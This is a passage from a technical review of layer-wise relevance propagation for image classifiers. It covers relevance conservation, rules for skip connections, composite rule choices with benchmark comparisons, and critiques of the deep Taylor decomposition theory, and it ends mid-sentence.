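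Software packages treat the bias differently. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) compared innsight and innvestigate on a single neuron with an input of 1, a weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, which gives an output of 0.75. Under the z+ rule, the input's relevance was 0.75 in innsight and 1 in innvestigate. According to the paper, this is probably because innvestigate counts the bias as a positive contribution even though it is negative.

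According to *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), relevance is conserved exactly only if the propagation rules lose none of it and the network's biases contribute nothing, for example because the network was trained with all biases at zero. Training with zero biases is not an option when the goal is to explain an existing network, and merging batch normalisation into the network's layers adds more biases.

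The ε rule loses relevance by design. *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation* (2026) gives the exact loss in a layer without biases, where neuron k loses a fraction ε/(|qₖ| + ε) of its relevance. This loss reduced the total of the three-pixel map from 8 to 5.87. Such losses compound with depth. If every neuron lost 5%, only 44% of the relevance would remain after the sixteen weighted layers of VGG-16. The loss can still be useful. Arras and colleagues note that ε absorbs relevance where a neuron's inputs are weak or contradictory, so a large ε keeps only the most salient parts of the explanation.

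Comparing the sum of the pixel relevances with the logit is a good way to catch programming errors, but it can miss lost relevance. If one neuron has a relevance of 5, another has −5, and both lose half, the total is zero before and after. If only the negative one loses relevance, the total goes up.

The z+ rule avoids the ε rule's losses but can have others. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* found that the z+ rule lost part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden activations can be negative.

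### Where two paths meet

Residual networks can break conservation because relevance travels back through each block along two paths. Each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks runs its input through three convolutions and adds the result to the input, which arrives by a shortcut called a skip connection. (In some blocks, the shortcut also resizes the input.) Relevance reaches the addition first, then follows both paths back to the block's input, where they meet. If each path carried the full relevance, the total would double at every block and end up 65,536 times too large.

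In *Visual Explanation Generation for Road Damage Classification by Using Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iida, Otsuki and colleagues describe this double counting and the opposite mistake of ignoring the skip connection. For their own network, which detects cracks in roads, they combined the relevance from the two paths, weighting each by 0.5.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, divide the relevance at the addition, before it enters either path. They tried equal halves and a split by size. If the skip connection delivers hₛ and the convolutions deliver hₘ, the split by size is

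Rₛ = R · |hₛ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|) and Rₘ = R · |hₘ| / (|hₛ| + |hₘ|)

The split by size divides R between the skip connection and the convolutions in proportion to |hₛ| and |hₘ|, so the two parts always add up to R. The original LRP can already handle a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, since the addition is then an ordinary neuron with two weights of 1, but it gives a different answer. If hₛ = 3, hₘ = −2 and R = 1, LRP-0 sends 3 to the skip connection and −2 to the convolutions, while the split by size sends 0.6 and 0.4. The split by size keeps the relevance values from becoming very large when hₛ and hₘ nearly cancel. But it ignores sign, using the same formula that Bach and colleagues used as their counterexample, and so gives the convolutions positive relevance even though they lower the activation.

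Otsuki and colleagues checked conservation on 100 ImageNet images by adding up the relevance at the pixels, at the first block and at the last block. All three totals matched the network's output, which in their case was the predicted probability.

Another test measured how well the maps ranked pixels. It adds pixels to a blank image, most relevant first, then removes pixels from the full image in the same order, and takes the difference between the areas under the two probability curves. Splitting relevance by size scored 0.545, and splitting it into equal halves scored 0.517. Both methods scored 0.510 when blocks with an unchanged shortcut sent all their relevance through the convolutions. All four versions conserve relevance, so conservation cannot explain the differences.

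Rounding the finished map to eight levels made a larger difference, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510, even though rounding generally does not conserve total relevance. The test uses only the order of the pixels, and rounding can change that order only by creating ties, so the gain must come from how the test orders tied pixels.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* reports visible artifacts in ResNet maps when the contributions from the two paths differ in magnitude. The paper's rule conserves relevance only up to a constant factor, so it must normalise the relevance from each path before adding the two.

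### Keeping totals on any network

Every new type of connection seemed to need another special rule. Lee and Millan Arias (December 2025) try to avoid this in *Always Keep Your Promises* with DynamicLRP, which applies conservation to each operation instead of each layer. Deep-learning libraries record each forward pass as a computation graph, whose nodes are elementary operations such as matrix multiplication or addition. DynamicLRP has a redistribution rule for each of 47 operations, so a network built from them needs no rules of its own.

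DynamicLRP splits relevance at an addition by the absolute size of the two inputs, as Otsuki and colleagues do. PyTorch doesn't store these inputs, because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the split and leaves a placeholder, called a promise. It continues through the graph until it finds an operation with stored values, recomputes the missing inputs from them, and then sends the postponed relevance down the path it has already covered.

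Skip connections can stall this search. The stored values may be at the operation where the two paths meet again, but that operation must first receive relevance from both paths, and one path cannot pass on its relevance until the values are found. In this case, DynamicLRP searches ahead for the values without passing on any relevance.

Lee and Millan Arias's rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 nodes (99.92%) in the computation graphs of 15 image, text and audio networks, including every node in ResNet-50 and VGG-16. This figure measures how many operations have a rule, not how much relevance reaches the input.

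They also compared DynamicLRP with Zennit, an established LRP library, on VGG-16. They blurred pixels in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. DynamicLRP scored 1.77 and Zennit 1.69, although the paper's text and table disagree about which images they used. DynamicLRP's lead came from the run that started with the least relevant pixels, while Zennit did slightly better in the other run. DynamicLRP was also slower, at 22 maps per second against 29, and used 2.3 GB of memory against 1.4 GB.

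### What one can say about a region

Because relevance is conserved, one can sum it over any part of an image. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* did this for 200 annotated photographs of cats and dogs, using VGG-16 with the z+ rule and one other rule. The head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. Relevance can also be summed in hidden layers, where the head's relevance and the body's passed through largely different feature maps.

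If relevance is conserved, the relevances of the head, the body and the background add up exactly to the output being explained. With the z+ rule and a positive output, each region's share also lies between 0% and 100%. Under LRP-0, a share can fall outside this range. In the original example, pixel 1 has a relevance of 9 and the logit is 8, so its share is 112.5%. A region whose total is near zero may be irrelevant, or it may contain strong evidence for and against the class that cancels out. In SGLRP, the starting relevances add up to zero, so a region's relevance can't be expressed as a percentage of the total.

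The share also depends on the rule and the treatment of biases. Pixel 1 holds 87.5% of the logit under the z+ rule. With the output bias of −2, LRP-0 gives it 150% or 112.5%, depending on whether the denominator includes the bias. So percentages from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same rule and treat biases the same way.

A region's share of the relevance also does not predict how much the score would change if the region were missing, as in the earlier example of pixel 1. If a dog's head holds 60% of the relevance, covering the head could lower the classifier's score by much more or much less than 60%. Finding out requires covering it and running the network again.

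## Which redistribution rule belongs in which layer?

Different layers can use different rules, such as LRP-0 near the output, another rule in the convolutions and a third at the pixels, and total relevance is still conserved. This combination is called a composite. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) describe composites as a practice that emerged tacitly because the maps looked better, and they set out to measure whether the maps were better. The usual composites use five rules besides those already introduced.

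### Five more rules

The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · [ α · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / Σₕ (aₕwₕₖ)⁻ ], with α − β = 1

Here (·)⁺ replaces negative values with zero and (·)⁻ replaces positive values with zero. Inputs that excited the neuron share α times its relevance, and those that inhibited it share −β times its relevance. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule. The other common choice, α = 2 and β = 1 (α2β1), restores negative relevance to the map.

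The condition α − β = 1 conserves relevance only at neurons that have contributions of both signs. Under α2β1, a neuron with only positive contributions passes on twice the relevance it received if the program drops the missing negative term. In the three-pixel network, this gives (28, −4, 0), which adds up to 24 instead of 8. Using the z+ rule at such neurons instead gives (11, −3, 0), which adds up to 8.

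The γ rule keeps all contributions but enlarges the positive weights:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺)

LRP-γ equals LRP-0 at γ = 0 and approaches the z+ rule as γ grows. In the three-pixel network, the relevance of pixel 2 rises from −1 towards +1 as γ grows and crosses zero at γ = 2/3, so the choice of γ can affect whether a pixel appears as evidence for or against the class.

Pixels need separate treatment because they can be negative. Preprocessing usually subtracts an average colour, which makes dark pixels negative, and the z+ rule assumes non-negative inputs. The bounded-input rule uses the lowest value a pixel can take, lᵢ, and the highest, hᵢ. With w⁻ = min(0, w),

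Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · (xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢwᵢₖ⁻) / Σₕ (xₕwₕₖ − lₕwₕₖ⁺ − hₕwₕₖ⁻)

The numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance from black if the weight is positive, and the weight's absolute value times the pixel's distance from white if it is negative. A dark pixel can therefore receive relevance from a filter that responds to darkness, whereas under LRP-0 a pixel with the value zero receives none.

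The w² rule suits inputs without natural bounds. It ignores the input's value and divides relevance in proportion to squared weights:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · wᵢₖ² / Σₕ wₕₖ²

The flat rule also ignores the weights and gives each of a neuron's n inputs Rₖ/n. If a filter has weights 3 and 1, the w² rule sends 90% and 10% of the relevance to its two inputs, while the flat rule sends half to each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that under certain LRP rules, an input with no influence on the output can still receive relevance. The flat rule is an example, since it gives an input with zero weight the same share as any other.

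The table shows each rule applied to the two filters of the three-pixel network. The output layer uses LRP-0, and pixel values can range from 0 to 4.

| Rule in the filters | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α2β1 with fallback | 11 | −3 | 0 |
| LRP-0 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| γ = 0.25 | 8.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
| γ = 1 | 7.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| z+ | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Bounded-input | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| w² | 4 | 4 | 0 |
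| Flat | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 8. The last two rules agree only because all the weights here are 1 or −1.

### One rule throughout

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri's *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* compared rules on VGG-16, applying each one to all the weighted layers. To test faithfulness, they measured the area between two blurring curves, as Lee and Millan Arias did, but blurred patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They used 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To test localisation, they measured the share of absolute relevance that lay on the animal in 200 photographs of cats and dogs. To test class dependence, they calculated the rank correlation between the maps for the network's first and second choices on 50 more photographs. A correlation of 1 means that both maps rank the pixels by absolute relevance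 in the same order.

| Rule throughout VGG-16 | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Logit left to biases | Negative relevance | Correlation between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 73.6% | 92% | 50% | 0.76 |
| z+ | 0.431 | 81.6% | 16% | 0% | 1.00 |
| α2β1 with fallback | 0.431 | 85.5% | 32% | 20% | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 0.419 | 78.5% | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 64.2% | 9% | 0% | 1.00 |
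| Signed Sinkhorn | 0.427 | 82.0% | 40% | 2% | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 57.7% | – | – | – |

The activity-weighted rule sends most of a neuron's relevance to the inputs that excited it if the neuron is strongly active, and to the inputs that inhibited it if the neuron is weakly active. The two Sinkhorn rules come from the paper's entropy principle. They take 22 and 93 seconds per image, while the other rules take about a quarter of a second or less.

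LRP-0 did badly on nearly everything. Half of its relevance is negative, and the sign alternates from pixel to pixel, so the values mostly cancel. Over the whole image, they sum to only 8% of the logit. They also cancel within each patch, which leaves the faithfulness score barely above that of a random map.

LRP-0 was also the least stable rule, with a 1.5% shift in the noise test mentioned earlier. Gibaru and Nyiri ran that test on 40 photographs. The noise switched 176 of the network's 13.6 million ReLUs and changed the largest activation in 2,785 pooling blocks, but the median change in the output was only 0.000005.

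The z+ and α2β1 rules shared the best faithfulness score, but each ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. Such a map can score well on the blurring test without explaining why the network preferred one class to the other because, as Gibaru and Nyiri note, the test favors any map that covers the object. The negative relevance in α2β1 did not make its maps class-specific. LRP-0's lower correlation of 0.76 is also weak evidence in its favor, since it shows that the map changes with the class but not that the map highlights the right evidence for each class.

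Kohlbrenner and colleagues saw the same weakness in a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat. When they used either LRP-0 or z+ in every layer of VGG-16, the maps for the two classes highlighted the same areas. They add that αβ rules assume positive activations, but a logit can be negative, which can flip the sign of the whole map. Under the z+ rule, for example, pixels that supported the class then appear as evidence against it.

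### How a composite divides the work

The usual composite has a different rule for each part of the network:

- In the fully connected layers near the output, LRP-0 or the ε rule with a small ε.
- In the convolutional layers, the γ rule or an αβ rule, usually with α = 1 or 2.
- In the first layer, the bounded-input rule or the flat rule.

LRP-0's noise builds up as relevance passes back through the network, so it does little harm near the output. The layers there also contain the weights that separate one class from another, and the z+ rule would discard the many negative ones. In the convolutional layers, reducing noise matters more than keeping the negative weights.

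In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues explain why the γ rule reduces this noise. If one writes each relevance as Rₖ = aₖcₖ, the rule becomes

cᵢ = Σₖ (wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) · [ aₖ / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) ] · cₖ

At γ = 0 and without biases, the ratio in square brackets is 1 for an active neuron, and the formula is the ordinary chain rule for the gradient. With a positive γ, the ratio shrinks gradually as the neuron approaches its cut-off, much as under the z+ rule. In the earlier example with contributions of 3 and −2.99, γ = 0.25 makes the ratio 0.01/0.76, or about 0.013. Samek and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image, whereas LRP gets its smoothing in one backward pass.

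The rule used in the lowest layers determines how detailed the map is. When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the flat rule to only the first three convolutional layers, the map still showed fairly local features, such as a cat's fur pattern. Applying it to all the convolutional and pooling layers produced a coarse patch over the animal, much like a class activation map (the precursor of Grad-CAM). Both maps depended on the class being explained.

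### Composites against uniform rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested composites on two networks. They ran CaffeNet, which is shallower than VGG-16, on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Many of these show several kinds of object, so there were about 15,000 image-class pairs. They ran VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each labelled with one class.

They measured the share of positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box. A high share is easier to get when the box is large, so they also computed a weighted score by multiplying the share by the ratio of the image's area to the box's area. A map that spreads relevance evenly across the image gets a weighted score of 1.

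| Method | VOC share | VOC weighted | ImageNet share | ImageNet weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α2β1, flat first layer | 53.2% | 2.716 | 71.4% | 1.902 |
| Composite, α2β1 | 50.4% | 2.475 | 69.3% | 1.797 |
| Composite, z+, flat first layer | 53.5% | 2.598 | 69.0% | 1.704 |
| Composite, z+ | 53.9% | 2.664 | 69.0% | 1.704 |
| LRP-0 throughout | 48.0% | 2.128 | 63.2% | 1.347 |
| α2β1 throughout | 45.2% | 1.843 | 70.6% | 1.702 |
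| z+ throughout | 40.3% | 1.486 | 69.9% | 1.609 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 47.0% | 1.943 | 71.0% | 1.640 |
| Even spread | 32.2% | 1.000 | 54.7% | 1.000 |

(The original table gives two ImageNet rows the same label. The one with 1.797 is evidently the α2β1 composite.)

On PASCAL VOC, every composite beat every uniform rule by a clear margin. On ImageNet, the advantage is much smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Using α2β1 throughout matched the z+ composites on the weighted score and beat three of the four composites on the plain share. Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out that αβ rules tend to highlight every object in view. This lowers their scores on PASCAL VOC, but hardly matters when an image contains one labelled object. LRP-0 was the best uniform rule on CaffeNet but the worst on VGG-16, which they attribute to VGG-16's greater depth (21 layers against 13, including pooling).

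These scores assume that the networks relied on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by painting over either the object or everything else with the average colour. Painting over the object lowered the logit of the correct class more, especially for small objects. The box is therefore a reasonable target, at least on average.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) made the comparison missing from both studies. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, they ran the same faithfulness and class tests on composites and a uniform rule. They used two ready-made composites from the Zennit library, which both apply the ε rule to the fully connected layers. One applies z+ to the convolutions, and the other applies α2β1. The uniform method was Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to using z+ in every layer. The images came from 50 ImageNet classes.

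On VGG-16 with batch normalisation merged into the convolutions, faithfulness was 0.36 for the uniform rule and 0.39 for both composites. The rules differed more in how closely a map resembled the map for a randomly chosen other class, on a scale where 1 means no difference. The uniform rule scored 1.00, the z+ composite 0.54 and the α2β1 composite 0.66. Changing the rule in the three fully connected layers therefore restored much of the dependence on class without reducing faithfulness. It also made the maps somewhat less stable, raising their average sensitivity to small changes in the image from 0.18 to 0.21 with z+ and to 0.34 with α2β1.

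### Beyond VGG-16

A composite that works on VGG-16 may not suit another network. On EfficientNet-B0, a newer and more compact convolutional network, Pahde and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 0.30 for the z+ composite and 0.27 for the uniform rule. The α2β1 composite did worse than both, at 0.20.

Gibaru and Nyiri found larger changes on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Unlike VGG-16, it uses skip connections, layer normalisation and GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU activation that lets small negative values through. To run LRP, they treated each normalisation layer as linear by holding its standard deviation fixed. They again tested only uniform rules, on the same 200 Imagenette photographs.

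The plain z+ rule lost 45% of the output in the median photograph. The loss occurred where a skip connection and the block it bypasses both delivered negative values, leaving no positive contributions to receive relevance. Letting the rule use the negative contributions at those points restored conservation and gave a faithfulness score of 0.216. LRP-0 also scored 0.216, although it had been close to random on VGG-16. Its attributions no longer equalled those of Gradient×Input, which scored 0.063, and the correlation between the two was only 0.12.

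The α2β1 rule can pass down relevance at every neuron whose absolute values add up to three times what the neuron received. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the total absolute relevance reached 21 times the output for the median photograph, although the signed total was still correct.

The activity-weighted rule scored highest, at 0.249. When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred all but the 10% of pixels this rule ranked highest, the network still chose the correct class for 47% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, compared with 41% for the repaired z+ rule. Rescaling the activity weights to allow for negative activations raised the activity-weighted rule's result from 47% to 53%.

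### Choosing by eye or by measurement

With five candidate rules for each of VGG-16's 16 weighted layers, there are about 150 billion possible composites, before choosing values for ε or γ. Someone who tries a few dozen and keeps the most attractive map will probably find a convincing one, whether or not it reflects how the network works.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues say that earlier work justified composites by human observation alone, and they mention a study that used the flat rule in several layers to make maps easier for people to read. *EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual reasons for matching rules to layers as theoretical and not rigorously validated. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* asks users to justify the rule they choose for each layer.

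Rules can be chosen by measurement. Pahde and colleagues divided VGG-13, a slightly shallower relative of VGG-16, into four groups of layers and tested every combination of six γ values from 0 to 10, with and without merging batch normalisation, which gave 2,592 settings. The value of γ in the fully connected layers had the most effect on how much the map depended on the class. The value in the first three convolutional layers determined the map's stability, and a high γ there improved every measure. These results support the general layout of composites, which favour positive contributions near the input and treat both signs alike near the output.

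Their search didn't produce a single best composite. The best setting differed for faithfulness, localisation and sparseness, and so did the resulting maps. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem when they used an evolutionary algorithm to tune the αβ rule separately for each layer of VGG-16, on a batch of 64 images. Tuning for faithfulness or stability gave broad regions, while tuning for sparseness gave sharp object outlines. Their faithfulness scores are hard to use because they define the measure as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but report averages as high as 2.24.

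Choosing LRP rules with the same test used to compare methods can also favour LRP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) used a faithfulness test to select the best combination of LRP rules for each of its models, which analyse gene activity in cells, then reported that LRP was the most faithful method on the same test. LRP may well be the best method there, but selecting the highest-scoring of several combinations raises its score even if the differences between them are partly luck. A fairer comparison would select the rules on one set of examples, test them on another, and tune the competing methods in the same way.

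## Do the rules follow from a deeper principle?

A mathematical derivation could settle the choice of rule without a benchmark. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) proposed one in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. All five had worked on the original LRP paper, whose choice of rules they described as mainly heuristic. Their derivation uses the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its value and slopes at that point.

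### One expansion for the whole network

The expansion needs a second image, x̃, for which the logit of class t is zero. Montavon and colleagues call this image a root point. If gᵢ(x̃) is the derivative of the logit with respect to pixel i at the root point, then

zₜ(x) = zₜ(x̃) + Σᵢ gᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + remainder

The first term is zero. If the remainder is small, the sum divides the logit among the pixels. Each pixel's share is then its difference from the root point times the slope at the root point. For a photograph of a building, the ideal root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and everything else unchanged. The trees and the sky would then get no relevance, because they would be the same in both images.

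Such a root point is hard to find. The obvious candidate is the nearest image with a logit of zero, but the search for it can get stuck, and Montavon and colleagues thought it required too much computation for ImageNet networks. The nearest root point may also be uninformative, because changes too small for a person to see can reverse a network's decision. The root point may therefore look just like the original image, and the differences between them may show nothing recognisable.

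The remainder can also be large. Montavon and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9. Their root point was the nearest image for which the output fell below a tenth of its original value. The resulting maps failed to account for a large fraction of the output. With a second hidden layer, the maps were noisy and incomplete.

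In a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if the root point lies in the same linear region as the image, where the gradient is constant. In a deep network these regions are tiny and may contain no root point. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018), in *Methods for interpreting and understanding deep neural networks*, describe an exception for ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, dimming the image scales the logit by the same factor and switches no neuron on or off, so an almost black copy of the image lies in the same region and has a logit close to zero. But using this copy as the root point gives the same shares as Gradient×Input, and so as LRP-0. For the three-pixel network, they are again (9, −1, 0).

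### Deriving the z+ rule

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single expansion with a small one for each neuron. For an active neuron k, the derivation has four steps:

1. Write the neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs. Assume that Rₖ = cₖaₖ, where cₖ is a positive constant. Then Rₖ = cₖ · max(0, Σₕ aₕwₕₖ + bₖ).
2. Choose a root point. Leave the inputs with negative weights unchanged and shrink those with positive weights by the same fraction λ, until the neuron's sum reaches zero. An input with a positive weight drops from aᵢ to ãᵢ = (1 − λ)aᵢ.
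3. Solve for λ. The sum has to fall by aₖ, and shrinking the inputs lowers it by λ · Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺. So λ = aₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺.
4. Expand around the root point. The slope of Rₖ with respect to input i is cₖwᵢₖ, and the input differs from its root value by λaᵢ if its weight is positive and by zero otherwise. The share is the product of the slope and the difference:

Rᵢ←ₖ = cₖ · λ · aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ⁺ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ⁺

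This is the z+ rule. Inputs with negative weights get nothing because the root point leaves them unchanged.

In the three-pixel network, filter A has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 4, so c = 2. Its inputs are 3 and 1, and only the first has a positive weight, so λ = 2/3 and the root point is (1, 1). The first pixel's share is 2 × 1 × (3 − 1) = 4, which is all of A's relevance.

Other root points give other rules. If vᵢ is the direction in which input i moves on the way to the root point, the same steps give

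Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · vᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ vₕwₕₖ

LRP-0 moves every input towards zero (vᵢ = aᵢ), while the w² rule moves them along the shortest path to a root point (vᵢ = wᵢₖ). The bounded-input rule moves inputs with positive weights towards the lowest allowed value and the others towards the highest. The table shows each rule's root points for the two filters, whose inputs are 3 and 1, when pixel values can range from 0 to 4.

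| Rule | Root point of A | A's shares | Root point of B | B's shares | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6, −2 | (0, 0) | 3, 1 | (9, −1, 0) |
| z+ | (1, 1) | 4, 0 | (0, 0) | 3, 1 | (7, 1, 0) |
| Bounded-input | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | (0, 0) | 3, 1 | (5, 3, 0) |
| w² | (2, 2) | 2, 2 | (1, −1) | 2, 2 | (4, 4, 0) |

Each filter's output is zero at all of its root points. The allowed range of pixel values excludes the w² rule, which needs a pixel of −1, but leaves the other three to choose from. One map can also combine different root points. In the table, the z+ rule compares A with the pixels (1, 1) and B with (0, 0), so the whole map has no single reference image.

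### What the derivation assumes

The z+ derivation for a deep network depends on several conditions:

- The inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU but often not at the pixels.
- The bias is zero or negative. Otherwise, the neuron can stay active even when all the inputs with positive weights are zero. With a bias of 2, for example, A would reach zero only if pixel 1 fell to −1.
- The slope at the root point is the slope on the active side. The root point lies exactly where the ReLU switches, so its derivative there is undefined.
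- The explained output is positive, and no pixel counts as evidence against it.
- The layers above also use the z+ rule, which keeps cₖ positive. Composites with LRP-0 near the output therefore fall outside the original derivation.
- The factor cₖ stays constant while the inputs move to the root point.

*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short version of the same work, also limits the z+ rule to ReLU neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias. Real networks also have positive biases. When Montavon and colleagues applied the method to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that absorbs relevance.

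For max-pooling, the derivation treats the ratio between the maximum and the sum of the activations as constant and divides relevance in proportion to the activations, instead of using the usual winner-takes-all rule. Filter B's activations of 4 and 3 would get 2.29 and 1.71 of its 4 units of relevance, and pixel 3 would end up with 1.14 instead of 0.

Montavon and colleagues also compared deep Taylor maps with those from LRP's αβ and ε rules. The deep Taylor maps looked similar across networks and datasets, while the best LRP settings varied. But the LRP maps were sharper and tended to put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. The authors left explaining this difference to future work.

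### Is a neuron's relevance its activation?

Gu and colleagues object that deep Taylor decomposition assumes every neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is true only at the last layer. For example, suppose the output is a₁ − a₂, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. The z+ rule gives the whole output of 2 to the first neuron, so its relevance is 2 although its activation is 3.

The version of the derivation for deep networks assumes only that relevance is proportional to activation, so the objection alone does not refute it. Here the factor is c = 2/3, but c changes with a₁. If a₁ falls to 2, its relevance falls to 1 and c to 1/2, and if a₁ falls to 1, its relevance is already zero. The derivation nevertheless keeps c at 2/3 and uses a root point where a₁ = 0.

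Montavon and colleagues argue that c depends only weakly on the activations just below the neuron, because the relevance in higher layers mainly determines it. They also tried a version without this assumption, training a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below it. On a digit network with two hidden layers, this version's maps were similar in quality to those made by treating c as constant. This suggests that the approximation did not visibly worsen the maps there, but a result from such a small network is weak evidence about VGG-16.

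Stopping at first order does not cause the trouble. Gu and colleagues proved that including all the higher-order terms would give the same rules under the same assumptions, which is unsurprising because an active ReLU neuron is linear in its inputs.

### Too little freedom or too much

People cite the theory as a reason to trust LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger, Saranti and colleagues that says LRP has a "theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". Sixt and Landgraf return to the general form of the theory, in which each layer's relevance is an exact function that is expanded again at the next step down.

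They first prove that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region in which a root point is valid. The root point must still lie in the linear region of the network above it, so the small expansions are subject to the same restriction that made the single expansion difficult.

They then consider root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. In this case, all the small expansions combine into a single one for the whole network:

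R(x) = R(x̃) + gradient at x · (x − x̃), pixel by pixel

With a black image as the root point and no relevance there, the Taylor decomposition is Gradient×Input. Fixed root points lead back to the noisy gradient that the method was supposed to improve on. They would otherwise be a reasonable choice, since one could search for a root point once per region and reuse it.

If the root points move with the input, the theory allows too much. Suppose a hidden activation a = 3 contributes 2a to the output, and its root point is ã = 1. Its relevance is 2(a − ã) = 4. The expansion one layer down depends on how fast this relevance changes with a, and that depends on how the root point moves:

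- If ã stays at 1, the relevance changes at a rate of 2.
- If ã = a/3, which is also 1 when a = 3, the rate is 4/3.
- If ã = 3a − 8, which is again 1 when a = 3, the rate is −4.

In the last case, inputs that raise the activation appear as evidence against the class. The theory includes recommendations for where to put a root point but does not restrict how it moves, so Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can use it to justify almost any explanation. They contrast this with Shapley values, which divide a game's payoff among its players and follow uniquely from four axioms, whereas deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable set of axioms.

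The z+ rule uses moving root points, but its derivation avoids the extra term by keeping cₖ constant. Sixt and Landgraf reply that this can be correct only if the root point stays in the same linear region as the input. They tested this condition on an untrained network with three layers of ten neurons, ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they computed the root points and checked whether the network's gradient was the same there as at the input. With LRP-0, the γ rule, the w² rule and the z+ rule, some root points had a different gradient from the input. Some produced exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between the two points could not explain that output.

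An untrained network is enough to refute a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in a trained classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect deeper networks to do worse because they have many more linear regions. However, a root point outside the region can still give the right share. In the three-pixel network, moving to A's root point under the z+ rule changes the image from (3, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2). Along the way, B's largest activation moves to the second position, and the network's gradient changes from (3, −1, 0) to (2, −1, 1). The root point would therefore fail the check, but A's relevance stays twice its activation along the whole path, so the expansion for A is exact, which is not guaranteed in a deeper network.

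### What defenders answer

Sixt and Landgraf found no review or extension of LRP that discussed these theoretical problems. The replies they quote defend the method on practical grounds. A 2019 overview of LRP by Montavon, Binder and colleagues advises users to examine how the network's layers behave and to find out which explanations people understand best. This advice is sensible for presenting a relevance map, but it offers no way to derive the rule from the network.

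In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek tested z+ maps on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes and found that the maps highlighted the objects each question was about well. They suggested that earlier reports of maps ignoring the upper layers might mainly apply to extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question changed the maps noticeably, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one left them looking the same. They attribute the good results to the network's design, which combines the question with the image features, so that the activations already point to the relevant object. The maps can therefore highlight the right object without explaining why the network chose its answer.

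### The flow that matches a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri's *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* gives the rules a different foundation that needs no root points. It treats relevance as a flow along the network's connections. The flow must deliver the logit at the explained output and nothing at the other outputs, and every hidden neuron must pass on exactly what it receives. Many flows satisfy these conditions, so the theory selects one by comparing each with a reference that assigns every connection a number ρᵢₖ based on the forward pass.

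The comparison uses relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. Let qᵢₖ be the fraction of neuron k's relevance that goes to input i, and let Kᵢₖ = ρᵢₖ / Σₕ ρₕₖ be the corresponding fraction in the reference. If all of these are non-negative, the relative entropy of the flow is

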